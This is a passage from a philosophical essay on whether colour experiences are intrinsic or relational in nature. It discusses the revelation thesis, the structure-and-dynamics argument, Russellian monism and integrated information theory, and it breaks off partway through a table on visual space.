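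Tsuchiya and Saigo also have to say what the arrows between experiences are. They can't simply be similarities, because an arrow from A to B and another from B to C require an arrow from A to C. Red is similar to orange, orange to yellow, and yellow to yellowish green, but red is not similar to yellowish green. Graded distances avoid this problem, provided people's judgements are consistent enough to behave like distances. The lemma is a good reason to collect comparisons with many colours instead of a few, but the metaphysical claim needs a separate argument.

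### Could intrinsic qualities be similar?

Lyre's main argument for the metaphysical claim is that the alternative is worse. He asks how we could account for the similarities between colours if colour qualia were intrinsic "and thereby unrelated". Clark argues along the same lines that if orange were self-contained, it would not have to resemble red. The resemblance would be an accident of how our vision works, and orange might have resembled blue instead. Lyre acknowledges that he has no knockout argument against intrinsicalism.

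The weak point in the argument is the word "thereby". Clark is wrong that self-contained properties can never necessitate a relation. Two people's heights determine who is taller, and intrinsic qualities could likewise determine how alike two colours are.

A better version of the argument starts from the question of what makes orange and red alike. The question is easy to answer for heights, because 190 centimetres is 160 centimetres plus another 30, so the two heights have a part in common. But if orange and red are simple, they have no parts in common, and it isn't very informative to say that they are alike because of what each is like. An intrinsicalist can reply that colours have a hidden inner structure. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* defends this idea but acknowledges that its account of colour is still a placeholder. An intrinsicalist can instead say that some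 simple qualities just do resemble each other.

Structuralists are not obviously better off, because they start from the similarities and so can't explain them by anything about the qualities. They might say that orange resembles red because the two patterns of brain activity are close together. But the distance between two patterns follows from the firing rates in each, just as a difference in height follows from two heights. So in the brain, the individual patterns explain the similarities, which is the order of explanation intrinsicalists propose for qualities. Structuralists can insist that experience depends only on the distances and not on the particular firing rates, and nothing in the colour data rules this out. But that is the point in dispute, and the similarity of colours doesn't independently support it.

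### Naming the dimensions

Chalmers presents structuralists with a dilemma about how to describe an experience completely. He simplifies by supposing that all experience is visual and consists of colours spread over a flat field. Two numbers give a position in the field, and three more give the colour there on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness scales. Each number runs from −1 to 1. A full description of someone's experience at a moment gives the three colour numbers for each position.

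We then have to decide how much to say about what the numbers measure. If we say that one number measures how reddish a colour looks, the description plausibly captures the whole experience. But "reddish" is the kind of word that structuralists hoped to do without, because it seems nobody can fully understand it without having seen red. If we say only that the numbers measure some dimensions of experience, the description is structural, but it might equally fit an experience of sounds spread over a flat field. A compromise is to say that the numbers measure colour without saying which number measures which aspect of it. Then (1, 0, 1) could stand for a bright red, if the scales are redness, blueness and brightness in that order, or for a bright blue, if the first two are swapped.

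Chalmers thinks structuralists are most consistent when they leave the dimensions unnamed and deny that the description leaves anything out. Clark's long sentence without colour names has this form. A structuralist can add to the description any irregularities that distinguish one dimension from another, and can say that no field of sounds could have exactly the structure of human colour vision.

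The dilemma therefore doesn't refute relational structuralism, because the unnamed description is inadequate only if experiences could share all their structure and still feel different. Chalmers thinks they could, mainly because of the thought experiment about the person in the black-and-white room. A structuralist has to deny that this person is missing a fact. Chalmers suspects that Carnap would have dismissed the supposed fact as meaningless.

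Even if the description leaves the dimensions unnamed, it has to say that they are dimensions of experience. Otherwise countless other things would satisfy it, a problem behind an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Lyre also accepts that structuralists must specify the nature of the relations at least in part. The most defensible relational structuralism therefore takes felt resemblance for granted and says that each quality is a place in a pattern of felt resemblances. This is different from claiming that experience is pure structure. The person in the room already knows what felt resemblance is from comparing shades of grey. A structuralist has to say that this knowledge and the complete pattern are all she needs to know how a rose looks.

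## Intrinsic qualia and the claim that experience reveals its own nature

Much of the appeal of intrinsic qualities comes from thinking about one colour at a time. Suppose a person sees the same shade of red in every direction. There is no orange or blue to compare it with, but the red still looks a definite way. The quality of the experience also doesn't seem to consist of anything simpler. A trained listener can pick out the notes in a chord, but people who stare at a red wall don't find parts in how it looks.

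Philosophers who defend such qualities disagree about how much we know about them. Ned Block holds that how an experience feels goes beyond what it represents and what it does in a person's mental life, but he does not define qualia as non-relational, and he thinks science could discover what they are. Martine Nida-Rümelin holds that people who think of an experience in terms of how it feels understand what having that feeling essentially consists in. Goff, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, likewise argues that the real nature of a pain becomes apparent to anyone who attends to it. He attributes to Galen Strawson a form of Russellian monism on which the way a pain feels is the real nature of the brain state that neuroscientists pick out by its causes and effects.

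The way redness seems cannot by itself show whether it is intrinsic, since water also seems simple but consists of molecules. Intrinsicalists need a reason to trust appearances more in the case of experience. The revelation thesis would provide one, because it holds that having an experience puts a person in a position to know the essence of its quality.

### From canary yellow to pain

In 1992, Mark Johnston gave the name "revelation" to the claim that an ordinary look at something canary yellow fully reveals the intrinsic nature of that colour. Anyone who thinks a canary's yellow is a way of reflecting light will reject this claim, because looking at a canary doesn't reveal how it reflects light. They could still accept the corresponding claim about experience, that having an experience of yellow fully reveals the intrinsic nature of that experience.

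Lewis (2010), in *Should a materialist believe in qualia?* (first published in 1995), called the claim that experience reveals its own nature the "Identification Thesis". He thought ordinary people assume that qualia enable us to recognise and imagine experiences, that they produce reactions such as pleasure and disgust, that they lead us to judge some colours more alike than others, and that we know exactly what they are. He took the last assumption very literally, to mean that a person who has an experience learns enough to rule out every possibility in which its quality is some other property.

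Lewis found this assumption natural but rejected it, because he believed qualia are physical. If the assumption were true and the painfulness of pain were the firing of certain neurons, people in pain could find that out by paying attention, but, as he remarked, "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!" He kept the other three assumptions, so his answer to the question in his title was "Yes and no".

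Goff has defended the thesis in several forms. Neels (2021), in *Goff's Revelation Thesis and the Epistemology of Colour Discrimination*, quotes two of them from Goff's 2017 book. Both concern a person who attends to an experience and forms a concept of it based wholly on that attention. According to full revelation, the complete nature of that type of experience is then apparent to the person, who can also be all but certain that the experience exists. Partial revelation is the same claim about some aspect of the experience. Goff prefers the full version.

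Trogdon's *Revelation and Physicalism* uses a weaker notion of partial revelation than Goff's, which requires complete knowledge of one aspect of the experience. For Trogdon, a concept reveals part of a property's essence if it characterises the property by at least one feature of that essence, even if it does not provide complete knowledge of any aspect of the property.

Lewis defined the essence of a thing as a property that it necessarily has and nothing else does. By that definition, red's exact place among the colours could be its essence even if intrinsicalism were true, since most intrinsicalists agree that red could not have had a different place. Kit Fine's narrower notion, from 1994, better separates structuralism from intrinsicalism, because it limits a thing's essence to what belongs in a definition of what the thing is. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set whose only member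 is Socrates, but that is no part of what it is to be Socrates. Intrinsicalists can likewise say that red necessarily resembles orange, but that this resemblance is no part of what it is to be red.

### The argument in four steps

With Fine's notion of essence, the case against relational structuralism goes as follows.

1. Having an experience of red puts a person in a position to know the essence of redness.
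2. So if that essence were or included a relation to other experiences, the person would be in a position to know that it did.
3. An experience of red does not put a person in a position to know any such thing.
4. So the essence of redness neither is nor includes a relation to other experiences.

In *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*, Liu reconstructs a similar argument from Lewis's essay. If redness had an inner structure, that structure would be essential to it, so experience would put people in a position to know about it. People notice no such structure, so redness is simple.

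Step 1 has to claim full revelation. If experience revealed only part of the essence, the relation might belong to the unrevealed part, and step 2 would not follow. Step 2 also depends on what kind of knowledge experience gives, as both Liu and Stoljar (2006), in *The Argument from Revelation*, emphasise. People who know no chemistry can know of H₂O that it is water without knowing that water is H₂O. If seeing red gave people only this sort of knowledge, they could think "it's *that* quality" and be thinking of a relation without realising it.

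Step 3 doesn't rely on revelation. It rules out noticing a relation however hard one attends, which is a stronger claim than that people don't usually notice one. Boghossian and Velleman support this step with their remark that red doesn't look as though it has neighbours, and Broi develops the point. If red's place among the colours were its essence, and experience revealed that essence, a sufficiently clever person who had seen only red could work out the rest of colour space.

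Liu's objection to functionalists, who define pain by its causes and effects, also applies to structuralists. People may be able to tell from a pain alone that it makes them wince and want it to stop, but biting into a lemon has those effects too. Adding bodily damage to the definition would help distinguish pain from the taste of lemon, but having a headache does not reveal anything about bodily damage. So experience might reveal part of pain's role, but not enough to single out pain. Similarly, an attentive person might be able to tell from seeing a red wall that its colour could have been duller, but that is true of many colours, and seeing the wall does not reveal the whole pattern of resemblances that singles out red.

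If the argument works, it refutes many theories besides structuralism, so step 1 needs strong support. Stoljar points out that the same reasoning would refute the view that experiences are thoughts in the mind of God, or that they are arrangements of pumpkins. It would also refute intrinsicalists who think that redness has a hidden structure within the experience. They might escape by adopting a proposal in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion* (2020) that introspection presents the many parts of an experience only all together. A structuralist cannot easily give the same reply, because the other colours are not parts of an experience of red.

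### Reasons to believe in revelation

Goff thinks that because we seem to know the nature of our pains, we have some reason to believe that we do. He argues that revelation would also explain two facts. Someone in agony after losing a leg can be more certain of feeling *like that* than anyone can be that there is a laptop in front of them. We also know without experiment that red is more like orange than like green, and we can't conceive of its being otherwise. Goff thinks this is because we grasp what red and orange each are and can then see that their natures are similar.

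Our certainty about our own experiences is the weaker evidence that experience reveals its nature, because knowing that something is present is different from knowing its essence. Stoljar notes that a person can know there is a diamond in their pocket without knowing that diamonds are carbon. Some physicalists hold that a thought about a present pain contains the pain, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes. Such a thought could never be wrong about whether there was a pain, but it would not reveal what pain is. Goff doubts that containing the pain is enough for rational certainty, but he grants it for the sake of argument.

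Our knowledge of similarities is harder to explain away, and Goff argues that no physicalist account explains both this knowledge and the certainty. Structuralists say we can't conceive of red without its resemblance to orange because the resemblance is part of what red is, but they still need to explain how we know this. If we know it by grasping part of what red is, they have accepted a form of partial revelation.

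In *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, Liu (2020) observes that revelation, if true, would explain why it seems true. She compares this with a physicalist explanation based on Pereboom's suggestion that introspection may misrepresent the qualities of experience. Stoljar divides revelation into two claims: that people who have an experience understand what it is, and that understanding an experience means knowing its essence. The first is plausible, but the second needs an argument, because people understand what diamonds are without knowing their essence. His analysis suggests that revelation may seem obvious only because the first claim is, which is a less dramatic explanation than misrepresentation.

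Stoljar also doubts that revelation is part of common sense. He argues that most people think a fox can feel pain, but not that it thereby knows the nature of pain. This objection doesn't apply to Goff's version, on which animals that cannot attend to their experiences learn nothing about the natures of those experiences. But it suggests that ordinary beliefs about pain are more modest than Lewis supposed.

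### Failing to notice a relation

One objection is that failing to notice a relation is different from noticing that there isn't one. Antoine Arnauld made a similar objection to Descartes, who thought he could clearly conceive of himself as a thinking thing and nothing more. Arnauld replied that someone could clearly understand that a triangle is right-angled and still wrongly deny that Pythagoras's theorem applies to it.

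Someone who accepts full revelation can reply that if experience puts us in a position to know everything essential about redness, attention should eventually reveal any essential relation. The objection therefore only gives us reason to doubt step 1 or to suspect that we haven't attended well enough. Broi argues that poor introspection is not a good explanation. People can count the faces in front of them, name the notes in a chord, and easily tell which of two colours is brighter when they see both. If one colour contained the information needed for that comparison, it would be odd that nobody can extract it. The structuralist's best response is to agree. A comparison needs two colours, and a person looking at a red wall sees only one, which is a reason to deny that a single experience reveals the whole essence of its quality.

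There is also evidence that people can miss differences between qualities even when they look for them. Neels argues that, under full revelation, two shades must be exactly the same in quality if a person attending to both cannot tell them apart. But in the cases behind Clark's matching method, x matches y and y matches z, although x and z look different. If matching shades were always the same in quality, x and z would be the same too.

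Neels cites an experiment in which Diana Raffman arranged 41 patches of coloured light in a circle that ran gradually from one green to a noticeably different one. Participants went round the circle comparing neighbouring patches until they judged two to be different. Raffman then asked roughly half of the participants whether they had noticed any of the patches change colour during the experiment, and all of them said no.

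Goff could reply that the experience of colour changes in small jumps, so that some neighbouring patches produce exactly the same quality, or that the look of y shifts depending on whether x or z is beside it. Both replies rely on disputed claims about perception. A simpler explanation is that people do not know everything about the quality of each shade. An intrinsicalist can accept that too, but then has to give up full revelation.

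Another difficulty for believers in revelation is that their view pushes them towards epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects. Goff acknowledges that introspection doesn't seem to show that our conscious states are essentially causal. By the reasoning of steps 1 to 4, producing effects would then not be part of what pain is. Goff has had to defend a way of resisting epiphenomenalism.

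### What intrinsicalists would have to find

Broi applies the demand for revelation to the intrinsicalists' own view. Intrinsicalists say that the natures of red and orange determine how similar the two colours are, so if experience fully revealed those natures, people should be able to find in each colour what determines the similarity.

One possible explanation of the similarity between experiences is a shared component, such as some reddishness in both red and orange. This may work for hues, but it works badly for loudness. Perhaps a loud sound contains every quieter level, as a ten-gram weight has a nine-gram part, but nobody who hears a single loud note hears the quieter levels inside it. Another possible explanation is the experiences' positions in quality space, but a position is defined by its relations to other positions, and experiencing a single colour doesn't reveal those either.

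That leaves the view that simple qualities resemble each other without further explanation, which Broi finds mysterious. Goff compares seeing the resemblance to seeing that a figure with three sides must have three angles, but we can explain that fact by how sides and corners fit together. Intrinsicalists could instead weaken the revelation thesis, and *Essence, Revelation, and Physicalism* (2021) offers a qualified version meant to avoid Broi's argument. But full revelation seems to require simple qualities, so its supporters cannot claim that it makes the similarity of colours easier to understand.

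### One nature known in two ways

Perhaps a person could know the whole essence of redness and still not recognise it as a relation. In 2012 Nic Damnjanovic defended a physicalist view of this kind, on which a person in pain and a neuroscientist can know the same essence in two different ways. Goff calls this "dual revelation" and objects that it would make beliefs far too easy to defend. People could say that a kindly woodland spirit was identical to the bark of the trees, and that chemistry and talk of kindness were two ways of knowing a single essence. Ockham's razor would give no reason to reject this, because they would be positing nothing beyond the bark.

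Structuralists are better placed than physicalists to answer this. Nothing in the feeling of pain suggests neurons, just as nothing in the idea of bark suggests kindness. But Goff himself accepts that anyone who knows what red and orange look like can tell, without further evidence, that they are alike. So the look of red and at least some of its resemblances are connected in thought, as Goff thinks two ways of knowing one essence should be. A structuralist who appeals to dual revelation is therefore not joining two unrelated ideas, though the connection doesn't prove that the look is nothing more than the resemblances, since intrinsicalists also expect it.

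Trogdon also thinks that the argument from revelation against physicalism fails. Someone can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, and can likewise think of an essential feature of redness under one description but not another. A concept might therefore capture every essential feature of redness without presenting those features as physical or as relational. If so, step 2 fails even if step 1 is true. Trogdon still sees a problem for physicalists, who would have to explain how our concepts come to reveal essences at all.

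### If experience reveals only part

A structuralist can accept partial revelation in Trogdon's sense. Trogdon thinks we know part of the nature of redness, roughly that a person whose experience has it thereby feels a certain way. Structuralists agree, and add that feeling that way consists in having an experience with a certain place among other experiences.

Structuralists could also say that experience reveals the essences of colours together rather than one at a time. Someone who has seen only red would then know little about its essence, while someone who has seen the full range of colours would be in a position to know all of it. This fits our confidence that we know what red looks like, because everyone who has that confidence has seen many other colours. But it also implies that someone who woke up to nothing but red, having never seen a colour before, would not fully know what their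 experience was like, which intrinsicalists will find hard to believe.

Goff considers another compromise, on which attention reveals only a quality's internal structure or causal role. He sees no reason why we should know only part of a quality's nature if we are in close contact with the whole quality, and he can't see how we could be certain that the whole is present if we are in close contact with just one aspect of it. But a person can be certain that a whole thing is present and still know little about it, as Stoljar's diamond suggests, so Goff's argument doesn't rule out partial revelation.

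Goff's partial version of revelation might still be enough for intrinsicalists. Relational structuralists say that relations *exhaust* phenomenal character, so they would be wrong if the aspect whose complete nature we know were not a relation, whatever else belonged to the essence of redness. Trogdon reports a related argument that Goff made against physicalists in 2011. If pain is physical, every part of its essence is physical, so knowing any part should show us something physical. Similarly, if redness is wholly relational, knowing any part of its essence should show us a relation.

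Trogdon's reply to Goff also applies here, since people may know a relation without recognising it as one. To refute structuralism, intrinsicalists therefore have to show that we can recognise some part of the essence of redness as non-relational, though not that experience reveals the whole essence. When people look at a red wall and no relation comes to mind, that is some evidence for intrinsicalism, but we would also expect it if redness were a relation to colours they were not looking at.

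## Russellian monism and the structure-and-dynamics argument

Intrinsicalists have another argument, which starts from physics. Physicists can say that an electron's charge makes it attract protons and repel other electrons, but they don't seem to say what charge is beyond what it does. If everything in physics is like this, and the look of red is more than how things are arranged and what they do, then even a complete physics would leave out the look of red.

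### The argument

Chalmers summarised this reasoning in three claims. With the third slightly weakened and a conclusion added, it goes as follows.

1. Physical truths are truths about structure and dynamics.
2. From truths of this kind, we can deduce only more truths of the same kind.
3. Not all truths about consciousness are truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So some truths about consciousness cannot be deduced from physical truths.

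Structure here means how things are arranged in space and time, together with the mathematical form of their possible states. Dynamics means how all this changes. Chalmers supports premise 1 by pointing out that physicists define properties such as mass by a range of possible values and the effects of those values. He wrote in 1996, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, that specifying a mass means specifying "a propensity to be accelerated by certain forces". Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics but not another kind of description, and he expects the same of future theories.

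On Chalmers's view, premise 2 is compatible with chemistry and biology emerging from physics in surprising ways. He thinks physical truths can entail truths about life only because being alive is a matter of how an organism functions, so the deduction starts with small arrangements and ends with large ones.

The conclusion is about what we can deduce, so it doesn't yet refute physicalism. Many physicalists accept a gap in our knowledge but deny a corresponding gap in the world. They compare this to the fact that water is H₂O, which nobody could have deduced from the meaning of "water". Chalmers replies that such cases elsewhere in science don't work the way these physicalists need, so the physicalists would have to make a special exception for consciousness.

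Premise 1 is also controversial. In *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, Mărăşoiu (2020) criticises Torin Alter's 2016 version, on which all physical truths are purely structural. Mărăşoiu argues that this is false of ordinary objects, even if it is true of particles. But in *Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics*, Alter and Pereboom (2021) argue that the premise can be much weaker, covering only the physical truths that concern structure and dynamics alone, whether or not there are others. The argument then concludes that some truths about consciousness go beyond structure, but leaves open whether they go beyond physics. This version is more relevant to relational structuralism, which is a claim about structure, not physics.

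### What Mary can learn in her room

The best-known support for premise 3 is a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Jackson's scientist, who is also called Mary but has all her fingers, has lived in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. She can also deduce anything that follows from those facts. One day she leaves and sees something red. It seems that she then learns what seeing red is like, so she can't have been able to deduce it. (Chalmers mentions a real scientist in a similar position, Knut Nordby, a Norwegian biologist who studied the physiology of colour vision and had no cones in his retinas.)

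Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. In *The Matter of Consciousness*, Alter (2023) argues that Jackson's original position was right and that the case refutes every standard form of physicalism.

Mary's books describe light, eyes and neurons. Chalmers adapts the case to argue against relational structuralism by also giving her every structural fact about the experience of seeing a rose, such as exactly how similar the rose's colour looks to every other colour. He thinks she still wouldn't know what seeing the rose is like.

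These two versions of the story support two readings of premise 3. On the first reading, some truths about consciousness go beyond space, time, causes and mathematics. Relational structuralists can accept this if they treat felt resemblance as basic. They can say that Mary never learned from her books on neurons that any two experiences felt alike. Chalmers holds that similarities between experiences are a distinctively phenomenal kind of structure, which nobody could deduce from the structures in physics.

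On the second reading, some truths about consciousness also go beyond felt resemblances. Relational structuralists deny this, so an argument against them can't use it as a premise without independent support.

Chalmers's version of the Mary case provides such support only if her ignorance shows that there is a fact she doesn't know, and structuralists can resist this in several ways. They can say that she gains only an ability, such as the ability to imagine red, or that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. They can also say that people can learn something by experiencing a thing that is nothing more than a pattern. Suppose someone who has never heard music reads a complete list of the intervals and note lengths in a tune. When they hear the tune, they seem to learn how it goes. But a tune remains the same in any key, so it is plausibly nothing more than a pattern of intervals and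 rhythms.

Intrinsicalists can answer that a perfect reasoner who had heard each interval separately could have worked out how the tune went. Structuralists could then say that Mary has never experienced the relevant intervals, because the greys in her room differ in lightness but not in hue. This is plausible, but it means nobody can fully understand resemblance in hue without having seen hues. Structuralists had hoped to avoid concepts that can't be fully understood without the relevant experience, such as Chalmers's example, "reddish".

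The Mary case therefore puts some pressure on structuralists, but mostly by way of an intuition that they have reasons to distrust.

### Getting a square from four points

Premise 2 faces an objection from geometry. Stoljar, in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, observes that relations between points in space can entail the shape of the region they make up. If four points on a flat surface are each one metre from two of the others and √2 metres from the third, they are the corners of a square. The distances are relations between points, but being square is a property the figure has in itself. So if truths about structure are just truths about relations, premise 2 is false, and perhaps the look of red could follow from relations among neurons as squareness follows from the distances.

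Alter (2009) replies that truths about consciousness are not *solely* about structure. "This pain is more intense than that one" states a relation, but it is also about the intensity of pain. Stoljar answers that the same is true in physics. "The Earth is heavier than the Moon" is about physical things as well as a relation. So if "structural" means "solely relational", premise 1 is false.

Pereboom's distinction between comparatively and absolutely intrinsic properties is more useful. The squareness of the figure is only comparatively intrinsic, because it reduces to relations among the points. Pereboom can therefore count a truth as structural if it concerns either extrinsic or comparatively intrinsic properties. The deduction from distances to squareness then goes from structural truths to another structural truth, so it is not a counterexample to premise 2.

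However, premise 3 now requires some phenomenal properties to be absolutely intrinsic. Stoljar gives the example of feeling as if one is touching velvet. Even if this feeling is intrinsic to the person, it might consist in relations among the person's parts, as squareness consists in relations among points. Stoljar considers this an open question.

Pereboom gave two arguments for a definite answer. The first is that introspection shows that such feelings are simple and that there is nothing more to them than it reveals. Stoljar replies that discoveries in metaphysics are not so easy, adapting Lewis's joke about neurophysiology. He also notes that most Russellian monists can't use this argument, because they think feelings are made of something more basic. Pereboom has since told Stoljar that the argument doesn't represent his considered view.

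In the second argument, we imagine a world that matches ours in every extrinsic and comparatively intrinsic respect, but in which nobody feels velvet. If we can coherently conceive of such a world, the feeling must involve something absolutely intrinsic. Stoljar replies that if the feeling is comparatively intrinsic, the description is incoherent, even if we haven't noticed. We would therefore have to settle whether the feeling is absolutely intrinsic before trusting the argument. He is right that the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who is undecided. But someone could make a similar reply to any argument from what we can conceive, so people who generally trust such arguments have no special reason to distrust this one.

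Chalmers later defined structural truths by their vocabulary instead. Coleman and Alter (2018), in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, follow him in calling a truth structural, roughly, if we can restate it using only mathematical and logical terms and terms for laws, space and time. "The figure is square" is structural by this definition, so the geometrical objection again fails to refute premise 2.

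Stoljar asks what the terms for space mean. In one account that Chalmers has favoured, they refer to whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. But then truths about space already entail truths about consciousness, and the argument was supposed to keep the two apart. If we drop the terms for space and time, too little is left. Stoljar imagines someone who knows that the Earth before life contained certain objects, with certain properties, linked by certain laws, and knows nothing about what kinds of objects, properties and laws they were. However long the list, this person couldn't deduce that a volcano had erupted. (Newman's objection of 1928 is a more general form of this problem.)

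Chalmers's best option is probably to leave the spatial terms undefined, since people seem to understand distance well enough without a definition. Stoljar objects that it is then unclear which terms belong on the list. This objection is fair, but less serious than the problems with the alternatives.

### What physics leaves open

If the argument succeeds, dualists conclude that consciousness exists alongside the physical world, while Russellian monists think it is in the part of the physical world that physicists don't describe.

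Bertrand Russell wrote that physicists give us equations for how things change, but as to what it is that changes, "physics is silent". In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested an answer. Physicists know atoms only through instruments, or what he called "pointer readings". We also know the matter in our own brains in a second way, because we experience its activity, and there we find consciousness behind the readings. Eddington guessed that whatever lies behind the other readings is similar in nature to consciousness.

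Contemporary Russellian monists usually state this guess in terms of quiddities. A ball tends to roll down slopes because it is round. Similarly, they say, an electron's tendency to attract protons must have some basis in what the electron is like, and this basis is a quiddity. Some philosophers prefer to call quiddities "inscrutables" because we know so little about them beyond the roles they are supposed to play. Alter and Coleman also use this name in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*. Russellian monists add that quiddities make up consciousness, or help to.

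Panpsychist Russellian monists think quiddities are themselves phenomenal properties, so there is something it is like to be an electron, though perhaps nothing we could recognise. Panprotopsychists think that no single quiddity involves experience, but that quiddities in the right arrangement amount to it. Panprotopsychism doesn't require conscious electrons, but it gives us even less idea of what quiddities are.

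Either way, the view lets Russellian monists answer Jackson's case without dualism. They can say that Mary's books described only structure, so she never learned the whole truth about the physical world. Critics have also used the case against panprotopsychists. If someone told Mary all about the quiddities too, and no single quiddity involves experience, it seems she still wouldn't know what red is like. Alter has replied that facts about quiddities might be impossible to convey in the colourless language of her books.

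Russellian monists also hope to explain how experiences can have effects. If quiddities are the basis of everything that particles do, and experiences are made of quiddities, then experiences are involved in causing behaviour. Robert Howell objects that a different quiddity could have been the basis of negative charge without changing how electrons behave, so quiddities seem to be "just along for the causal ride". One response is that few causes necessitate their effects. Striking a match can cause it to light, even if it might not have lit under different laws of nature.

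Russellian monism doesn't automatically favour intrinsicalism about colour qualities. Like Lyre, a Russellian monist could separate what makes a state conscious from what it is like. They could then say that quiddities explain why there is any experience at all, while an experience's place among other experiences makes it an experience of red. To support intrinsicalism, quiddities have to contribute to the difference between red and other qualities, or at least to what red itself is like, and this is what the theory has most trouble explaining.

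### Few ingredients, many qualities

Physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties, such as mass and charge, so there are presumably few kinds of quiddity. Yet people experience thousands of colours, along with smells, itches and moods. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining how so few quiddities could produce so many experiences the palette problem, by analogy with a painter who has to mix every colour from a few paints.

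Mixing can produce variety. The philosopher Louis deRosset suggested that a taste might seem simple even if it combines sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami. If each of these came in ten strengths, there would be 100,000 combinations, but all of them would be tastes. Mixing tastes in new proportions will never produce the look of orange, so the basic ingredients can't be much like tastes, colours, or any other quality that belongs to a single sense.

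Panprotopsychists can readily accept this, since they don't think the ingredients have phenomenal character. Panpsychists can say that the experiences of particles are radically different from ours. Amy Kind has questioned whether such properties, if different enough, should still be called phenomenal.

A television screen produces a huge range of colours from three kinds of dot, but this example doesn't help the theory. The dots send light of different wavelengths to the viewer's eye, and the blending happens in the viewer's visual system rather than on the screen. The example therefore assumes a system that can already produce all the colours, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

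Russellian monists can also argue that a few kinds of quiddity, arranged differently, could produce many kinds of experience, just as twenty-six letters are enough to write every book in English. Many of them already say that experience depends on quiddities together with structure. Experiences of red and green might therefore consist of the same quiddities in different arrangements.

This is probably the best answer to the palette problem, but it uses structure to explain much of what intrinsic qualities were supposed to explain. It doesn't follow that relational structuralism is true, because the arrangement would be inside the experience of red and would not consist in red's similarity to orange. And if the same arrangement of other quiddities would have produced a different quality, then what red is like also depends on which quiddities are arranged. But Russellian monists need some reason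 to believe that the quality would have been different. Once arrangement accounts for all the differences among the qualities we know, those differences no longer give us a reason to think that the quiddities matter.

### A smooth red wall and a brain full of particles

A red wall can look smooth and unbroken, but the brain of the person looking at it contains billions of separate cells, which are themselves made of particles. If the experience is made of the quiddities of all those particles, Chalmers asks, why isn't it "a disunified, jagged collection of phenomenal spikes"? Stoljar has called this the structural mismatch problem. It is a version of the combination problem, which goes back to William James and which Chalmers considers easily the most serious problem for Russellian monism.

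The match between colour similarities and activity in V4 doesn't help resolve the mismatch between a single smooth expanse and the many cells that are active when someone sees it, because the match concerns similarities between the brain's responses to different colours.

Russellian monists could reply that the quality belongs to a large pattern of neural activity as a whole, and isn't made up of the quiddities of particles. Chalmers objects that if everything the particles do already has a complete cause, the quality of the whole pattern makes no difference to anything. Russellian monists who give this reply lose their explanation of how experiences have effects.

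Pereboom offers a different answer, based on Leibniz's view that our perceptions contain far more detail than we notice. The look of red might seem simple only because introspection fails to represent its many parts. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Alter and Pereboom describe this response as partial. It may explain how red could have hidden parts, but not how those parts would add up to red.

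This answer also has a cost for intrinsicalists, because it conflicts with full revelation, on which the four-step argument against relational structuralism depends.

Goff argued in 2015 that quiddities cause our experiences without constituting them. The mismatch is then less puzzling, because an effect doesn't have to resemble its cause. But his view requires extra laws connecting quiddities with experiences, much like the laws dualists need to connect brains with minds. Critics object that the view then fits consciousness into the physical world no better than dualism does.

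Relational structuralists can more easily explain why the wall looks smooth. They can say that no part of it looks different from the parts next to it, which requires only that the visual system register no differences there. Nothing in the brain has to be smooth. Russellian monists who think that experiences are made of quiddities must also explain why billions of ingredients, which on their view each have their own nature, together feel like one expanse of red.

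## Views on which quality is structure inside a single experience

Russellian monists hold that the experience of red includes quiddities because they think structure alone could never constitute a colour. Other theorists agree that red has its own character regardless of what else a person experiences, but they hold that this character consists entirely in how the parts of a single experience are related. In Pereboom's terms, it would therefore be only comparatively intrinsic.

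The most developed view of this kind is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi founded. In Nautilus' *Is the Hard Problem Really So Hard?*, the science writer George Musser reports Tononi telling him that the theory tries to "completely avoid any intrinsic quality in the traditional sense". The slogan of Tononi's group is "all quality is structure". They mean the structure an experience has in itself, so they reject both quiddities and relational structuralism.

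### Building a structure from causes and effects

Most scientists who study consciousness start with the brain and ask which processes produce experience. *Integrated information theory* (2026), an assessment of the theory, describes Tononi's approach as tackling this problem backwards. Tononi's group start with features they think every possible experience has and ask what a physical system would need to match them. One of these features is unity. They argue that anyone who tries to imagine an experience that isn't unified ends up imagining two experiences, each unified. They also hold that every experience exists for itself and is specific, definite and structured.

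The physical counterpart of unity concerns causes and effects. The present state of a unified system carries information about the whole system's state one step earlier and one step later, and some of that information is lost if we treat the system as separate parts. According to the theory, a set of units is conscious if it is maximally unified.

To work out what the system's experience is like, a theorist has to examine every group of units inside it. Suppose eight units, A to H, form a row in which neighbours affect each other. The present state of C, D and E together might limit which states certain units could have been in a moment ago and could be in a moment from now. If the group sets limits that its members do not set separately, its cause and effect make up a "distinction". When the causes and effects of different distinctions concern some of the same units, the overlap is a "relation".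 All the distinctions and relations form the system's cause-effect structure, and the theory's central conjecture is that the experience is identical to this structure. Eight units already form 255 groups, with many more possible overlaps, so nobody can yet compute the structure for a system anywhere near the size of a brain.

### Why visual space feels extended

*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) applies the theory to the feeling that things are spread out in space. People rarely think of this feeling as a quality like redness, but Grasso and colleagues suggest that without it, colours would all lie on top of one another, as odours do. They use "spot" for any region a person can distinguish, from the smallest patch to the whole visual field.

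A spot needs several features to feel like part of an extended space. The table applies their definitions to the row of eight units, with C, D and E as the spot.

| Feature of the spot | What it would feel like otherwise | Counterpart in the row |
|---|---|---|
| It points to itself | Slipping away, as moments of time do | The cause and effect of CDE both concern C, D and E |
| It includes smaller spots | A point with no size | CDE covers CD |
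| Larger spots include it | The whole visual field | BCDE covers CDE |
| It connects with its neighbours | At no definite distance from them | CDE and DEF overlap in DE, which is also a spot |
| It fuses with its neighbours | Part of a fragmented space | CDEF covers CDE and DEF and nothing else |

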